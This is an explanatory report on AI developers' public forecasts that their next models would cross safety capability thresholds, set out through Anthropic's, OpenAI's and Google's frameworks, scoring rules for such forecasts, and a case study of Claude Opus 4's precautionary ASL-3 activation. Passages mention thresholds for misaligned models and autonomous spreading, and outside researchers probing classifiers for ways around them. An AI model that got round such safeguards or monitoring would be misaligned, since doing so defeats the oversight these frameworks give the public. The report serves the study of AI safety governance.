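# Developers' forecasts that their next AI models would cross safety thresholds, and how they turned out

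## What a safety threshold is, and when a forecast about one has come true

Several companies that build advanced AI models publish safety frameworks, which are policies on what they will do if a model becomes dangerous. A framework lists abilities that would worry the company, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and commits it to stronger safeguards once a model has them. Each of these abilities is called a capability threshold. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first version of its framework in September 2023. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind had published theirs by May 2024, when sixteen companies promised policies of this kind at the AI Seoul Summit, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of the three frameworks by the non-profit METR.

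Outsiders mostly learn what a developer found from the system card, a report that comes out with a model and covers its testing, risks and safeguards. OpenAI committed in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) to keep publishing its findings with every frontier release.

Some developers have also announced that a model they had not yet released would probably reach a threshold. These forecasts are harder to check than weather forecasts because the threshold is a written description, and no single test score can show whether a model meets it. The company that made the forecast also decides whether the model reached the threshold.

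### The thresholds

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. In the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in May 2025, the baseline is ASL-2, which consists of usage rules, training the model to refuse harmful requests, and security good enough to stop most opportunistic attackers. For deployment, ASL-3 requires Anthropic to make the model robust to persistent attempts at misuse. For security, it requires Anthropic to protect the model's weights (the trained numbers that make up the model) from theft by most attackers, except states that specifically target the company. ASL-4 security would also cover state-level attackers, but Anthropic had not yet defined the ASL-4 standards in May 2025.

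An ASL is a set of safeguards, though before October 2024 Anthropic also used the term for models. The difference matters for scoring forecasts because Anthropic can apply ASL-3 safeguards to a model without having found that the model reached the threshold that requires them.

Most discussion of ASL-3 is about the CBRN-3 threshold, which concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain, produce or deploy such a weapon. Anthropic compares what would-be attackers could do with full access to the model against what they could do with the online resources available in 2023, assuming they have funding and up to a year but no specialist expertise. It acknowledges that this comparison is hard to make in practice. It also keeps a list of the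 specific capabilities that would worry it, which it considers sensitive and does not publish.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical. A model is High if it significantly increases the risk, through existing routes, of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model is Critical if it opens a new kind of route to such harm, with no ready precedent. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing a High model. For a Critical model, it also needs them during development, whether or not it plans a release.

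Google DeepMind (2024) introduced Google's term for a safety threshold, the critical capability level. To set one, Google identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and takes the smallest set of abilities a model would need to follow them. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) added a lower tier, tracked capability levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. Google also sets alert thresholds a little below the critical levels to give early warning.

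The table uses Anthropic's wording of the levels from May 2025, OpenAI's from April 2025 and Google's from April 2026. In Google's rows, a safety case is a written argument that the severe risks have been reduced to an acceptable level.

| Developer and level | What the model can do | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with basic technical training obtain, make or deploy CBRN weapons | ASL-3 deployment and security safeguards |
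| Anthropic, CBRN-4 | Substantially improve the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state | ASL-4 safeguards (expected) |
| Anthropic, AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Anthropic researcher | ASL-3 security and a written case on the risks of misaligned models |
| Anthropic, AI R&D-5 | Dramatically accelerate the rate of effective scaling | At least ASL-4 security |
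| OpenAI, High, biology and chemistry | Give novices meaningful help in creating known threats | High-standard security; misuse safeguards before release |
| OpenAI, Critical, biology and chemistry | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or complete the making of a threat with no human involved | Halt development until it has specified Critical-standard safeguards |
| OpenAI, High, cybersecurity | Automate whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice | As for High in biology, plus safeguards against a misaligned model in large-scale internal use |
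| OpenAI, Critical, cybersecurity | Unaided, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems, or run novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal | Halt development, as above |
| OpenAI, High, AI self-improvement | Match the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as assistant (2024 baseline) | High-standard security |
| OpenAI, Critical, AI self-improvement | Fully automate AI research, for example by producing a new model generation in a fifth of the 2024 time, for several months | Halt development, as above |
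| Google, CBRN uplift 1 | Help low- to medium-resourced actors enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Safety case before general release; security level 2+ recommended |
| Google, cyber uplift 1 | Help with high-impact cyber attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Same |
| Google, harmful manipulation 1 (exploratory) | Systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with severe expected harm | Same |
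| Google, ML R&D acceleration 1 | Speed up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates | Safety case, also for high-risk internal use; security level 3 recommended |
| Google, ML R&D automation 1 | Automate any Google team that works on AI capabilities, at comparable cost | Same, with security level 4 |

AI R&D-5 is the only Anthropic entry that includes a calculation. Anthropic estimates that between 2018 and early 2024 the effective compute of the best models grew about 35-fold a year: 4.2 times from more hardware, 2.8 times from better algorithms and 3 times from improvements after training. A model, or the pace of progress around it, meets the threshold when two years of that growth happen in one year, an increase of 35 squared, or roughly 1,000-fold.

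Anthropic has since replaced the CBRN pair with CB-1, for help with non-novel chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2, for help with novel ones.

Anthropic's CBRN-3 threshold and OpenAI's High level in biology both concern the help a model gives people with modest training, but the companies measure that help against different baselines. OpenAI's baseline is the tools of 2021, and Anthropic's is those of 2023. Google's is a world without generative AI. A model could therefore pass one company's threshold and stay under another's. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI complained that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories hold to comparable standards.

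### Who decides that a model has reached one

Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of the framework, decide whether to release a model. They work from a Capability Report, which contains test results and an argument that the model is still far enough below each threshold. If they decide to release the model, they share the decision and the report with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic also consults on changes to the policy.

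Under this procedure, Anthropic must show that a model is safely below the threshold. If it cannot, it must "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold", even if it has not shown that the model is dangerous. That means applying ASL-3 safeguards and doing a further assessment to confirm that the model does not need ASL-4. Anthropic warned in a footnote that there might be a substantial period when its models were not demonstrably close to a threshold but it still could not rule out the risk.

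OpenAI first runs automated tests, setting in advance the score on each that would indicate a possible crossing. The biology tests cover the stages of making a weapon, from the initial idea to release, including troubleshooting laboratory work. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, receives the results and can either decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for deeper research, such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies. OpenAI calls the group's finding a "holistic judgment", so a high test score alone does not mean that the model has crossed the threshold.

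The group only makes recommendations. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the group's members, makes the final decision and can act without the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision and demand reports on it, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI's more recent *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the process more loosely, stating that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the group and overseen by the committee.

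Google is the least specific of the three. Its staff assess a new frontier model against the critical levels before the model's first general release. Then "the appropriate governance function", which Google does not name, judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Google acknowledges that these assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

All three companies may ask outside experts for evidence or opinions, but none lets an outsider make the final decision on whether a model has crossed a threshold.

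### The five parts of a self-forecast

A developer's complete forecast about its own models would include a domain (biology, cybersecurity, AI research), a threshold within it, the model expected to reach that threshold, the probability, and a deadline. Anyone could later check a forecast that had all five, but most real ones lack a probability or a deadline.

Developers' forecasts usually omit details needed to judge them. In February 2025, Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet that there was a "substantial probability that our next model" would need ASL-3 safeguards. This identifies the model, and so roughly when the forecast can be checked, but gives no date or numerical probability. Without a number, the forecast's score depends on how readers interpret "substantial". The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting accuracy, is the squared difference between the stated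 probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0. If the event happens, a reader who took "substantial" to mean 30% would score the forecast at 0.49, and one who took it to mean 80% would score it at 0.04.

In its system card for the research agent deep research, OpenAI said it expected its models to cross the High threshold in biology "in the near future". It did not say which model would cross it, how likely this was, or by what date. Such a forecast can come true, but without a deadline it can hardly be proved wrong.

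A forecast should be scored on its original wording rather than on later retellings. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (May 2025) says the company had earlier noted that progress suggested "future models would soon be near or cross the threshold". A model that came near the threshold without crossing it would satisfy that version.

### The scoring rules

Each self-forecast ends in one of five outcomes.

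- (a) Threshold determined to be crossed. The developer states that a model has reached the level. OpenAI's sentence in OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, "We now believe Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold", is enough. A statement that a model "may" have reached it is not.
- (b) Precautionary activation. The developer applies the safeguards without having determined that the model crossed the threshold. Anthropic used this form when it wrote that it "could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard", and it left itself free to return to ASL-2 later.
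- (c) Named model released below the threshold. The model in the forecast comes out, and the developer finds that it falls short. If the forecast was about the "next model" and several appear together, the most capable one counts.
- (d) Still open. No model has settled the forecast.
- (e) Threshold redefined first. The developer changes or drops the threshold before any model settles the forecast, so that the predicted event can no longer happen as described.

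Only outcome (a) literally fulfills a forecast that a model will cross a threshold. Outcome (b) is weaker because it establishes only that the developer could not show the model was safe enough for the old safeguards. It comes closer to fulfilling a forecast that a model would need new safeguards, but the developer's own caution helps produce it. This report therefore always counts (a) and (b) separately. Outcome (c) is a miss, which is possible only if the developer specified a particular model.

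Outcome (e) needs a limit because these companies often revise their frameworks. Rewording a threshold does not count as redefining it if the ability in the forecast still marks the same level in the new text. For instance, when Anthropic clarified its AI research threshold in April 2026, it said that the substance had not significantly changed. Adding a higher level also does not affect a forecast about a lower one. In February 2025 Anthropic had one threshold for weapons and one for AI research, as it had announced in *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, and it did not add the higher weapons threshold, CBRN-4, until that March. Anthropic clearly redefined a threshold in October 2024, when it turned its threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive on their own into a checkpoint, which prompts more testing but no new safeguards. Any forecast about that threshold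 that was still open at the time would have ended in (e).

The rule matters for OpenAI's forecasts at both the start and the end of the period. On 7 February 2025, OpenAI (2025) said it was already revising its framework, including the risk thresholds, so its forecast that month was about a text that would soon change. In August 2026 it announced another rewrite, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The April 2025 wording was still in use in late October, judging by Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), but forecasts still open under it could end in (e).

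Developers tend to repeat their warnings, so this report counts all statements about the same crossing as one event. Otherwise, a company could improve its record by issuing the same forecast every month. Crossing the High threshold and crossing the Critical threshold count as separate events, even within one domain.

The lead time is the number of days from the forecast to the day the developer announces the outcome. If the developer made several statements, there are two lead times, one counted from the first statement and one from the last. A company that warned on 1 March and again on 1 June, then announced a crossing on 1 July, would have lead times of 122 and 30 days. The longer one shows how early the company first warned, and the shorter one shows how much notice its latest warning gave.

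## Why developers forecast their own thresholds: the rules and the first attempts, 2023 to 2024

Around the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, Anthropic described its safety levels as if-then rules. If a model has certain dangerous abilities, the company will not release it or train a more powerful one until certain safeguards are in place. A company could follow such a rule and still wait to start work on the safeguards until a test had found the abilities. It then could not release the model or train a more powerful one until the safeguards were ready.

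Safeguards on this scale take planning. In its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic listed what ASL-3 security would involve, including an inventory of all the software used in development, cryptographically signed builds, hardware from security-minded suppliers, and systems that let staff use a model's weights without touching them directly. In 2023 it also guessed that ASL-4 security would need new research and several years of planning. A year later it estimated that meeting the ASL-3 security standard would occupy roughly 5–10% of its employees. OpenAI wrote in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) that many of the measures for dangerous models, such as hardening its security, "require adequate lead time to implement". By April 2025 OpenAI expected its systems to be capable of severe harm "soon", and wrote that safeguards now called for "a new level of planning and coordination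 across the company".

Early warning also has commercial value. In 2023 Anthropic committed to pause training or delay releases whenever its models' abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle, and to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. A company that expects its next model to cross a threshold can build the safeguards during training and may avoid a pause.

### Testing intervals and the safety buffer

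A developer can get some warning without forecasting if it sets its tests to trigger before a model is dangerous. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds work this way. Anthropic's 2023 policy did too, and it quantified the safety margin.

Developers train models in discrete sizes, and serious tests for dangerous abilities are slow, so a model can pass a threshold between one test and the next. To prevent this overshoot, Anthropic would test a model every time its effective compute had grown fourfold, including during training, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. It would also design the tests to trigger early, aiming for a 6x safety buffer between the trigger and the real threshold.

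Effective compute is roughly the amount of computation it would have taken to train the same model without any improvements in technique. If a company doubles its hardware budget and finds a method twice as efficient, effective compute goes up fourfold.

A model that falls just short of triggering a test can grow by almost 4x before the next one. Because the trigger sits 6x below the threshold, the model is then still 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5x short of the threshold. Anthropic can keep training while it runs the tests, provided they finish before the model grows by another 1.5x.

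The time this allows depends on the growth rate. At Anthropic's estimate of 35x a year, growing 6x takes about six months (12 × ln 6 ÷ ln 35). The table repeats the calculation for each part of that estimate.

| Growth counted | Per year | Time to grow 4x (testing interval) | Time to grow 6x (whole buffer) | Time to grow 1.5x (worst-case margin) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More hardware only | 4.2x | 11.6 months | 15.0 months | 3.4 months |
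| Hardware and better algorithms | 11.8x | 6.7 months | 8.7 months | 2.0 months |
| Hardware, algorithms and improvements after training | 35x | 4.7 months | 6.0 months | 1.4 months |

The bottom row matches Anthropic's 2023 definition best, because that definition covers improvements in fine-tuning as well as in the main training. It is also the least certain, because the factor of 3 for improvements after training was Anthropic's informal estimate. These figures are averages over years, and growth can be faster within a single training run. For example, a four-month run that uses its hardware evenly goes from a quarter of its total compute to all of it in the last three months.

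On the bottom row, the buffer gave Anthropic six months at best and about six weeks at worst. Six weeks is enough for testing, which Anthropic later said should ideally take about a month, including the decision, but it is very little time to build a security programme that needs 5 to 10% of employees. The buffer protected Anthropic against training a dangerous model by accident, but if a test triggered before the safeguards were ready, the policy required Anthropic to pause training and work out whether the test had been too cautious. If the test had been right, training would stay paused until the security measures were in place.

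OpenAI chose a shorter interval three months later and set no numerical buffer. It promised to test whenever effective compute had more than doubled, which takes a little over two months if it grows 35x a year, and after any major algorithmic breakthrough.

### Rules that call for a forecast

Anthropic's 2023 policy also gave forecasts a minor role. Before each training run, the company would estimate what the model would be able to do, including how likely it was to reach the next ASL. These estimates were internal and "not hard commitments", and were meant to inform executives and the board.

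Forecasting had a larger role in OpenAI's framework of December 2023. The company planned to forecast how risks would develop "so that we can develop lead times on safety and security measures", and Aleksander Madry of OpenAI gave the same reason in a statement that Senator Chuck Schumer's office put online. OpenAI's Preparedness team was responsible for the forecasts. It was to study how dangerous abilities grow with scale and report monthly to the Safety Advisory Group, the company's leadership and the board, including an early warning if it saw a higher risk level coming.

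OpenAI also committed to act on these forecasts. At the time, it rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical, both with and without safeguards. Its main duties applied if models without safeguards "reach (or are forecasted to reach)" a given level, so a forecast of high or critical risk obliged OpenAI to prepare the safeguards for that level.

OpenAI was less clear about when it had to act. Its rules set the deadline at the moment the model reached the level, so after a forecast the company could keep training while it prepared. But the framework ends with a stricter, invented example, in which staff discover a better way of prompting models and calculate that a model in training will reach critical risk in cybersecurity within six months. The Safety Advisory Group and the chief executive agree, and OpenAI stops training that model until it has safeguards that will bring the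 risk back down to high. Under the rules alone, it could have kept training for up to six months while it prepared.

Neither company promised to publish its forecasts. OpenAI's reports were for its staff and board, and Anthropic's estimates were for its leadership. The companies therefore chose to release the public forecasts of 2025 and 2026, and they could have kept private any internal forecast that turned out to be wrong.

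In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the 6x buffer and relied on forecasting instead. It wrote that the science of testing was "not currently mature enough to make confident predictions about the precise buffer" a model needed. From then on, a full assessment had to include "informal forecasts about the likelihood that further training and elicitation will improve test results" before the next round of tests. Elicitation means getting the best performance out of an existing model through fine-tuning, prompting or better tools. Staff had to estimate how much widely available techniques would improve and how the model would score on the same tasks next time. Anthropic said it wanted to improve these forecasts until it could rely on them for judgments about risk, which implies it could not yet do so.

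The case for keeping a model at ASL-2 also came to depend on a prediction that the model was unlikely to reach any threshold without surprising advances in techniques for improving finished models. If a model was only just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold growth until the ASL-3 measures were ready.

Anthropic also tested less often. It kept the fourfold interval but stretched the three-month one to six, because testing every quarter had left its teams too little time to improve their methods. By its own estimate, techniques applied after training were worth 3x a year, or about 1.7x in six months. A model just short of both triggers could have gained almost 4 × 1.7, or nearly 7x, since its last full assessment. The old buffer would not have covered that, so more depended on the informal forecasts. (Anthropic has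 since rebuilt the policy around a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports.)

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, goes further on timing. Companies that sign its Safety and Security chapter commit to estimating when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their models have reached so far. Because the estimate includes a date, outsiders could check it if the company publishes it and doesn't change its risk tiers in the meantime.

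### The first published forecasts

Anthropic's first policy contained two loose predictions. The company's experts had tested Claude 2, its best model at the time, and judged that it sometimes gave hard-to-find information useful for catastrophic misuse, but too unreliably to pose a significant risk. Anthropic concluded that there was "a real risk that the next generation of models could qualify" for ASL-3, but said it did not know how much larger a model would have to be to do so.

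The next generation, the Claude 3 family, came out in March 2024. The *Claude 3 Model Card* included the catastrophic risk assessments that Anthropic had promised in the policy. In October 2024 all of Anthropic's models were still at ASL-2, so the event had not happened. A "real risk" that something "could" happen might mean a probability of 10%, so it would be unfair to call the statement a miss, and it does not count as a self-forecast, which has to describe a crossing as likely.

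Anthropic's other prediction was that the ASL-3 requirements would be "difficult, binding constraints that may become relevant in the next year or two", meaning by September 2025. It activated ASL-3 as a precaution in May 2025, twenty months after publishing the policy. The timing was right, but the word "may" made this prediction about as difficult to prove wrong as the first.

Anthropic published the first numerical forecasts in May 2024, in an evaluation report on Claude 3 Opus, the largest model in its family. Its teams estimated that after three more months of work on elicitation, with no further pretraining (the main stage of training), the model would have a roughly 30% chance of passing the warning line for autonomy, a 30% chance of passing at least one of the lines for CBRN weapons, and a 5% chance of passing the lines for cyber attacks. A reader quoted the passage in the discussion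 under *Anthropic reflections on our responsible scaling policy*, a post on the forum LessWrong in which the company reviewed its experience with the policy.

Anthropic called these warning lines yellow lines. A red line marked abilities that required ASL-3 safeguards. The yellow-line tests were designed to be easier than the red-line tests, so that a model that failed them would also fail the red-line tests. A model could therefore pass a yellow-line test without having reached the red line. If a model did pass one, Anthropic had to pause training and deployment until it had either put stronger safeguards in place or designed new tests showing that the model was still below the red line.

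The autonomy test in the 2023 policy helps explain why a few months of elicitation might matter. Anthropic listed five sample tasks, each of which would take a human expert two to eight hours, such as writing a simple program that spreads to undefended computers. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, and it met the warning level by passing half of the tasks. Under this rule, a small increase in a model's success rate can greatly raise its chance of passing. A model that succeeds on 3% of its attempts has a 26% chance of passing a given task, since 1 − 0.97¹⁰ = 0.26. If better prompting raises its success rate to 7%, the chance doubles to 52%.

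The three estimates can be combined to give the chance that Claude 3 Opus would pass at least one yellow line, which the quoted passage does not state. If the three domains were independent, that chance would be 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.95, or 53%. They probably were not, because a technique that improves a model at one kind of task often helps with others, and in that case the chance is between 30% and 53%. Anthropic's staff thus saw a substantial chance that three months of work on a released model would force the company to pause or to write harder tests.

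This forecast has all five parts of a complete one, but it is very hard to score. Anthropic warned in the same passage that the yellow lines would probably change at the next update of its policy. One employee who had contributed to the estimates wrote in the discussion that people were reading too much confidence into the 30%. The employee's own estimate had included uncertainty about which lines Anthropic would draw for the next round, while colleagues might have had the current lines in mind, so the 30% may be an average of answers to somewhat different questions.

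The forecast was also conditional on the three months of work. By 20 June 2024 Anthropic had released a newer model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and had less reason to spend that effort on the old one. The closest thing to a resolution is the statement in the October 2024 policy that all of Anthropic's models remained at ASL-2. That could mean that Claude 3 Opus never passed a yellow line, or that it passed one and Anthropic then showed with new tests that it was below the red line. The same policy stopped treating the autonomy threshold as a trigger for safeguards, which removed any later chance to resolve the autonomy forecast. If the model would have passed none of the lines, the Brier scores are 0.09 for autonomy, 0.09 for CBRN and 0.0025 for cyber attacks, all better than the 0.25 for a guess of 50%. The count of self-forecasts excludes these estimates because nobody can confirm that outcome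 from the published results, and because a 30% chance of passing a warning line is not a statement that a model will probably cross a threshold.

They did start an argument about what a forecast should oblige a company to do. The reader who had quoted the passage asked how high the probability would have to be before Anthropic treated the line as already crossed. The policy told Anthropic to test models using elicitation close to the best available, because anyone who stole a model could keep improving it. It seemed reasonable to the reader to count some of the expected improvement in advance, discounting improvements that were further off.

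The employee disagreed and thought it was reasonable to keep going almost regardless of the probability. The employee argued that a further margin would be redundant, because a yellow line already came before the red line, and the red line came 6x before real danger. If someone found a much better elicitation technique, Anthropic would rerun the tests ahead of schedule. The estimates were meant to guide research, and a high one showed it was worth investing in harder tests or in elicitation. The employee wrote that tying a pause to the estimates would risk "some pretty nasty epistemic distortions". People have a reason to give a lower estimate if they know a high one will stop their colleagues' work.

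That last point is a serious objection to OpenAI's 2023 rule, under which a forecast alone could trigger duties. The point about redundancy is weaker, because it holds only if the buffer is large enough. Anthropic gave up the 6x figure five months later because it did not know how large the buffer should be.

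## Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards, February to May 2025

Anthropic made its first clear forecast about its own models on 24 February 2025, the day it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It had judged the model "sufficiently far away" from the ASL-3 thresholds to release it with ASL-2 safeguards. But it wrote in the *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* that "there is a substantial probability that our next model may require ASL-3 safeguards".

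Anthropic included the sentence twice in the card, each time explaining that it was based on recent CBRN testing, so the forecast was about the CBRN-3 threshold. The other area that might have called for stronger safeguards was autonomous software work, where the model solved 23% of a set of hard programming problems, well below Anthropic's cutoff of 50%. Anthropic said it was sharing its expectations because most frontier models might soon become this difficult to assess.

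### The evidence in February

Nobody can safely test whether a model would help a novice build a biological weapon, so Anthropic used substitute tests. Most were rule-out tests, in which a low score lets Anthropic conclude that the model lacks the dangerous ability. A high score is much weaker evidence that the model has it, because a model can answer biology questions well and still be unable to guide someone through a whole weapons project.

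Anthropic's closest substitute for a real attack was a planning trial. Participants had 12 hours over two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the other could also use a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Average scores were 24% without the model and 50% with it among outside participants, and 27% and 57% among Anthropic employees. In both cases the uplift, meaning the ratio of the two averages, was about 2.1.

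Anthropic had decided before the trial that an average score of 80% among participants using the model would indicate ASL-3 abilities. It had also estimated that an uplift of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable, and that an uplift of 5 or more would add significant risk. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was below all three thresholds.

This trial could not have reached the threshold of 5, because participants scored 24% without the model and even perfect plans would have given an uplift of only 4.2. In practice, only the 80% average could have shown that the model had the ability. Anthropic had worked out the figures of 2.8 and 5 for a real-world trial, which would also test laboratory skill, access to materials and persistence, and it used similar ones for the written trial to be cautious.

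Scores also varied widely around the average, and one employee working with the model scored 91%. But every plan, including the best, contained critical mistakes that would have made it fail in the real world.

In another test, which Anthropic developed with Deloitte and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, the model had to work out by itself how to acquire a dangerous virus, including designing the workflow and laboratory protocols. A score below 50% would rule out ASL-3 abilities, and a score above 80% would count towards ruling them in. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69.7% under the most cautious scoring method, so the result was inconclusive.

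The model must get all 13 parts of the task right to succeed, so a score of 69.7% is further from success than it looks. A model that got each part right 70% of the time, independently of the others, would complete the whole task in about 1% of attempts.

The remaining results were mostly reassuring. Anthropic compared the model with experts who had relevant doctorates on 33 questions about biological weapons. It set the threshold at matching or beating the experts on 27 questions, and the model beat them on 17. Deloitte's specialists spent three days questioning the model. They found that it was sometimes more accurate than its predecessor, an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but still made errors that would have stopped a real attempt.

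These results explain the "not yet". Uplift was below 2.8, no plan would have worked, and the experts saw no need for ASL-3.

Anthropic had reason to say "perhaps next" because it was running out of tests that could clear a model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its predecessor had both beaten human experts on a virology quiz with images. Anthropic had also stopped accepting LAB-Bench, a public set of questions on laboratory skills, as a rule-out test, because its models now scored too well on it. The score on the long virology task fell between its two lines, so only the planning trial, the 33 questions and the expert interviews could still show that a model was safely below the threshold. In the planning trial, an uplift one third higher would have reached 2.8. Anthropic's policy required it to show that a model was safely below the threshold, so a moderately better model might need ASL-3 simply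 because Anthropic could no longer do so.

The assessment had also become harder. Anthropic normally has one team write a report on a model's abilities and a second team criticise the report. The first results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were confusing enough that the two teams went through several rounds of this.

The published scores support the forecast less than this suggests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as well as its predecessor in the planning trial, on the image quiz and on the 33 questions, and only slightly better on LAB-Bench. Someone extrapolating from those four results would have expected little improvement in the next model.

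Anthropic had other reasons to expect more from its next model. It reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave better advice at key steps towards a weapon, made fewer mistakes at critical steps and stayed useful through longer conversations. It also withholds some weapons results and thresholds that it considers too sensitive to publish. And it presumably knew a good deal about the next model, whose training data would run to March 2025.

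### Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4

Anthropic released two models on 22 May 2025, 87 days after the forecast. Claude Opus 4, the more capable of the two, was the first model Anthropic had put under ASL-3. It kept Claude Sonnet 4 at ASL-2.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the two models says the company had not determined whether Opus 4 had passed the CBRN-3 threshold, but could not clearly rule it out. It calls the new safeguards a "precautionary, provisional action". Anthropic did rule out that Sonnet 4 had passed the threshold and that either model needed ASL-4 safeguards.

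The table shows the results beside those from February. Anthropic changed the planning trial and the virology test in between, so the columns are only roughly comparable.

| Test | Anthropic's lines | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial: average without and with the model | 80% with the model indicates ASL-3 | 24% and 50% (outsiders); 27% and 57% (staff) | 25% and 42% | 25% and 63% |
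| Planning trial: uplift | Up to 2.8 acceptable; 5 or more a significant added risk | About 2.1, later regraded to 1.53 | 1.70 | 2.53 |
| Long virology tasks | Below 50% rules out; above 80% rules in | 69.7% (one task) | 55% and 63.5% (two tasks) | 83% and 72% (two tasks) |
| Weapons questions on which the model beat experts | 27 of 33 | 17, later given as 18 | 17 | 17 |
| Expert interviews | Experts' judgment | Critical errors; ASL-3 not needed | Some improvement, too little to increase harm | Substantially more risk in parts of the process |

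Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 was below 2.8, the level that Anthropic had described as acceptable, but Anthropic judged it "sufficiently close" that it could not rule out ASL-3. In February it had treated 2.1 as far enough below that level. It has not published a rule for how far below 2.8 a result must be to rule out ASL-3.

Caution is reasonable because each group in the trial had only 8 to 10 people and their scores varied widely. If each group had nine people and the margins Anthropic reports are standard deviations, the rough 95% range for the uplift is 1.8 to 3.6 for Opus 4 and 1.2 to 2.5 for Sonnet 4. On those assumptions, the trial could clear Sonnet 4 but not Opus 4, which matches Anthropic's decisions.

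Deloitte had also revised its grading. Under the new rubric, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's uplift fell from about 2.1 to 1.53, so Opus 4 had improved on it by about 65%. The regrading weakens part of the evidence for the forecast, because the next model needed an 83% improvement to reach 2.8 on the later figures, rather than the one-third it had seemed to need in February.

Opus 4 crossed one of Anthropic's published thresholds. It scored 83% on the first of two virology tasks, where a score above 80% counts as evidence that a model has reached CBRN-3. Anthropic said that the model's scores on both tasks raised its level of concern, but it did not conclude that Opus 4 had reached CBRN-3.

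That score is limited evidence on its own. It is the best of five attempts, and most of the improvement over Claude 3.7 Sonnet came from the part of the task that involves designing genetic sequences. Opus 4 stayed below 80% on the second task and did no better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the weapons questions, though Anthropic considers the weapons test unreliable because people grade the answers by hand. Everyone in the planning trial still made critical mistakes.

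In another new test, models had to design DNA fragments that would assemble into a dangerous virus and also evade the screening that DNA suppliers use. All the models could meet one requirement or the other, but none could meet both.

The two new models differed most clearly in the expert interviews. Several outside partners said Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested. Deloitte's specialists found that Sonnet 4 was about as capable as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and clearly less capable than Opus 4.

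Anthropic's evidence for clearing Sonnet 4 also had gaps. The model scored between the two thresholds on both virology tasks, a range where Anthropic's rule calls for more evaluation. The planning trial also used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the released one. Anthropic said it would do more testing but did not expect the result to change its decision.

Under a different part of its policy, Anthropic also aimed to have ASL-3 security in place, or nearly so, by the time a model could do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Both new models passed one test for this ability and failed the other. Anthropic did not give these results as a reason for activating ASL-3, so they don't affect whether the forecast about weapons came true.

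### The decision Anthropic made in advance

In the activation report released with Opus 4, Anthropic disclosed that after launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet it had decided to apply ASL-3 safeguards to its next, most advanced model "even if we had not yet determined that they were necessary". The test results therefore do not fully explain why Opus 4 had these safeguards.

Anthropic's reasons were that it wanted the safeguards ready before it needed them and expected to need practice in running them. It also noted that as models get closer to a threshold, it takes longer to work out whether they have crossed it.

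The report does not date the decision but places it after the forecast, so Anthropic was not predicting something it had already decided to do. After the decision, though, Anthropic was more or less certain to activate the safeguards unless tests clearly ruled out the threshold, as they did for Sonnet 4. The activation is therefore weaker evidence that the forecast was right about the model. Anthropic did not say what it would have done if tests had clearly ruled out the threshold for Opus 4.

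Anthropic used the 87 days to prepare. Its main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, which are separate AI models that read users' requests and Claude's answers as they appear and block dangerous material. Before the launch, Anthropic added them to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and paid outside researchers to look for ways around them. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons. For security, Anthropic limited how fast data could leave its systems and required a second person's approval for some actions.

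Anthropic also had to decide whether these measures were good enough to count as ASL-3. The policy asks for protection against "persistent attempts" at misuse, and Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) acknowledged that there were several reasonable ways to read this. The company chose to put significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm rather than try to block every path. It accepted that its protection was weaker against an attacker who needed only a little help from the model.

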